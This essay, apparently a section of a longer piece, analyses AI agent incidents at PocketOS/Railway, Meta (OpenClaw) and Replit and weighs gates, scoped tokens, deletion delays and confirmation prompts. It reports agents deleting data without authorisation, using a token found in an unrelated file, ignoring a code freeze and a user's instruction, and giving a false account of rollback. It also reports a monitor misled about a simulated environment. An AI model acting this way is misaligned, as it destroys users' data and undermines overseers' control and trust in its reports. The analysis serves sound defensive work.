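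The agent was working on a routine task in staging, a copy of the system for testing. When a credential didn't match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It found a Railway access token in an unrelated file and ran this command in a shell, a program that carries out typed commands:

```
curl -X POST [Railway's API]
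  -H "Authorization: Bearer [token]"
  -d '{"query": "mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: \"3d2c42fb-...\") }"}'
```

The program `curl` sends web requests, and `volumeDelete` needs only the volume's identifier. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it gave access to everything in the account.

The deletion took nine seconds and removed the volume's backups too. The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars whose bookings had vanished, and Crane helped the rental companies rebuild their records from payment histories, calendars and emails.

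In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's account of the incident, Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes that the company later recovered all the data. Railway keeps offsite backups in case of disasters such as hardware failure. But customers could not have counted on such a recovery. In *Postgress volume lost*, a support thread about a deletion eleven days earlier, a Railway employee told a customer that the same API call deletes a volume immediately and permanently. Customers had 48 hours to undo a deletion made through Railway's website.

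### An inbox at Meta

Fortune (2026) describes a February 2026 incident involving an email agent used by Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta. The agent, OpenClaw, ran on her own Mac mini. TechBriefly (2026) reports that she asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had performed well for weeks on a test inbox, but on her main inbox it started deleting emails. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

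Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports Yue's likely explanation, which is that her main inbox was large enough to trigger context compaction. In this process, an agent shortens its earlier conversation to make room for more, and instructions can be lost.

The agent had permission to delete emails, although its task was only to review them. TechBriefly reports that it deleted more than 200, while the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* describes an attempt to delete them, so it is unclear how many were lost.

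### A code freeze at Replit

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was testing Replit's coding agent. Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*, reports that the agent deleted data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the system. SaaStr says the agent received eleven warnings in capital letters.

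The agent later identified the command it had run as `npm run db:push`, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*. Scripts with this name usually change a database's structure to match the program's code. The command reached live data because the development and production versions of the app shared one database.

The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation described the rollback feature. Since the agent was wrong about the rollback, it may also have been wrong about the command.

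### What a gate would have needed

The answers in this table are an analysis of the three cases and not findings of the reports.

| Question | PocketOS | Meta employee | Replit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the call well formed? | yes | almost certainly, since deletions began | yes, if the agent named the right command |
| Which precondition would have refused it? | production does not use this volume | the user has approved deleting these emails | no code freeze is in force |
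| Which fact did the gate need, and from where? | the volume's environment, from Railway's records | the approval, from a button outside the conversation | the freeze, from a switch that only the user controls |
| Where could a gate stand? | at the agent's shell or Railway's API | between OpenClaw and the mail account | at the agent's shell or the database |

A type check could have stopped the PocketOS call only if the ontology had separate classes for staging and production volumes. With a single class, `Volume`, the identifier would have passed. When Crane asked the agent to explain, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. The gate would therefore have to get the volume's environment from Railway and treat a volume that serves both environments as production.

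In Yue's case, the approval should list the emails it covers, so that permission to delete ten newsletters doesn't extend to the rest of the inbox. If the gate stores approvals outside the conversation, compaction can't affect them. A gate that checked a pause switch before every deletion would also have let Yue stop the agent from her phone.

The Replit command doesn't name a database, so a gate would have to find the target in the project's connection settings. Even then, a rule that allowed the command only on development databases might have failed, because Lemkin's team didn't know that the two versions shared a database and could have recorded it as a development one. A rule based on the freeze would avoid this problem, but CPO Magazine notes that Replit seemed to have no way of making the agent obey a freeze. The freeze was only an instruction to the model, so a gate would have had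 no setting to check.

### Simpler protections

Read-only access to the mailbox would have prevented Yue's loss without an ontology. The agent could still have done its whole task, which was to read emails and suggest what to delete. The mail provider would have enforced the limit however the agent sent its requests.

A narrower token could also have protected PocketOS. Crane writes that every Railway token has full access, but Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment. He concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious. A token limited to staging would have blocked the deletion. But if Crane needed the token to manage production domains, the token would have needed access to production without permission to delete volumes. Crane therefore wants tokens limited by operation as well as by environment.

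Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made through its API. For this incident, a delay works better than a precondition, because it doesn't depend on judging the call correctly and doesn't block legitimate deletions. The delay would also raise the deletion's score in a reversibility check such as POLAR's. A delay on deletion can't help if an agent publishes the data.

After the Replit incident, the company began separating development and production databases, and its documentation now describes them as separate. With separate databases, the same command run in development would have damaged only test data.

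A confirmation step might have prevented all three losses, but it can interrupt a lot of ordinary work. *Ensuring proper AI security controls* (Lambert, 2026) describes a personal assistant that holds every tool call until the user approves it, unless the tool is labeled read-only. Each approval covers only the exact call the user saw and expires after ten minutes.

Lambert writes that this control would have stopped both the PocketOS and the email deletions, but doesn't test the claim. The claim is plausible for the emails if OpenClaw had no other way to access the mailbox. Lambert's app groups at most six similar calls in one prompt, so 200 separate deletions would require at least 34 prompts, and a user might stop reading them. To stop the PocketOS deletion, the control would also have had to hold shell commands for approval, which would constantly interrupt a coding agent.

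### Why a shell is hard to check

A shell tool usually has one important parameter, which is plain text:

```
run_command(command: Text)
```

A command that lists files and one that deletes a production database are both valid text, so they pass the same schema and type checks. The gate has to work out the action type from the command itself. It could recognise `volumeDelete` in the PocketOS command and ground the call to `delete_volume`. But if an agent sent the same request from a Python script it had written earlier, the command would show only the script's name.

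No program can determine what every possible script will do, so a gate that relies on reading code must refuse some harmless scripts or allow some harmful ones.

Familiar commands can be dangerous too. Prisma, which makes database tools, traces most data loss caused by agents to a handful of commands that change a database's structure. One of them, `prisma migrate reset`, erases the whole database, and older versions of Prisma's software suggested running it when they couldn't handle the database's current state.

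Some commands are harmful only with the wrong settings. Older versions of Prisma's software erase a temporary copy of the database, called a shadow database, before planning a change to the real one. Prisma warns that if a developer has entered the real database's address in the shadow setting, planning a change will erase the real data. It gives the example of a developer who found every table in a production database empty in late July 2026, ten minutes into an agent session. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, describes what appears to be the same case and adds that backups restored only part of the data. A contract for the planning command would need the precondition that the two addresses point to different databases. The gate would have to read both addresses from the project's settings, since neither appears in the command.

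One solution is to replace the shell with typed tools. Abdelwahab recommends Railway's own Model Context Protocol server, which offers a fixed set of tools and short-lived tokens, and writes that "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue" with it. This is true at most for an agent with no other access, because an agent that also has a shell and a stored token can bypass the server, as the PocketOS agent did.

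Coding agents usually need a shell to run programs and tests. Their developers can keep production credentials out of the shell's environment and enforce preconditions at the service that holds the data. Railway's API receives the operation name `volumeDelete` and a volume identifier no matter which script sends the request, so a gate there can check the request against Railway's records. That gate has no access to what the user asked for, so rules about the user's goal still have to be enforced closer to the agent.

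### When the recorded environment is false

Rules that treat production and test systems differently depend on a correct record of which is which. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained access to outside companies' systems during security tests. According to the prompts, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet.

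A gate that allowed attacks only in simulations would have allowed the attacks on real companies if its ABox had been filled from the same description of the test, because it would have contained "this environment is a simulation". One of Anthropic's monitors failed in a similar way when the company tested it on the incidents. It missed one incident because it relied on the model's reasoning that the environment was a simulation.

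A separate program could test the claim by trying to reach an outside address from the same machine before the agent starts. If the connection succeeded, the gate would not treat the environment as a simulation. Blocking outside connections at the network would be safer, because the block would work even if the ABox were wrong.

### What case reports cannot show

These incidents show that such failures can happen, but not how often. Estimating a rate would also require the number of similar calls that caused no harm. Unusual cases attract more coverage, and an agent that deleted a less prominent person's emails might never have made the news. More reports have followed. For example, *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a coding agent that deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. An increase in reports could mean that agents fail more often, or just that more people use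 them.

Case reports also leave out most of the failures that existing checks prevent. When a check blocks a harmful deletion, the company keeps its data and has little reason to publish a report.

The case reports also don't show how much legitimate work a gate would have refused. If one deletion in 10,000 is a disaster, a gate that refuses 99% of disasters and 2% of legitimate deletions would refuse about 200 legitimate deletions for every disaster it stopped. If one in 100 is a disaster, it would refuse only about two. The gate might be impractical at the first rate and well worth having at the second, but the case reports don't include the disaster rate or either refusal rate.

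Hindsight also makes preconditions look better than they are, because someone who knows how an incident ended can nearly always find a condition that would have stopped it. In a fairer test, people would write the contracts without seeing the incident, then run them on complete logs that include successful deletions. Such logs are rarely public, and The Stack notes that Lemkin's prompts and the full sequence of events in the Replit case remain unpublished.

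The people who describe an incident may also have a stake in it. Crane had contacted lawyers when he published his account, and Abdelwahab wrote on Railway's blog. Crane also relies on the agent's written "confession" to explain why it broke its rules. A language model's explanation of its action can be convincing even if it doesn't give the real cause, so the logged command is better evidence than the confession.
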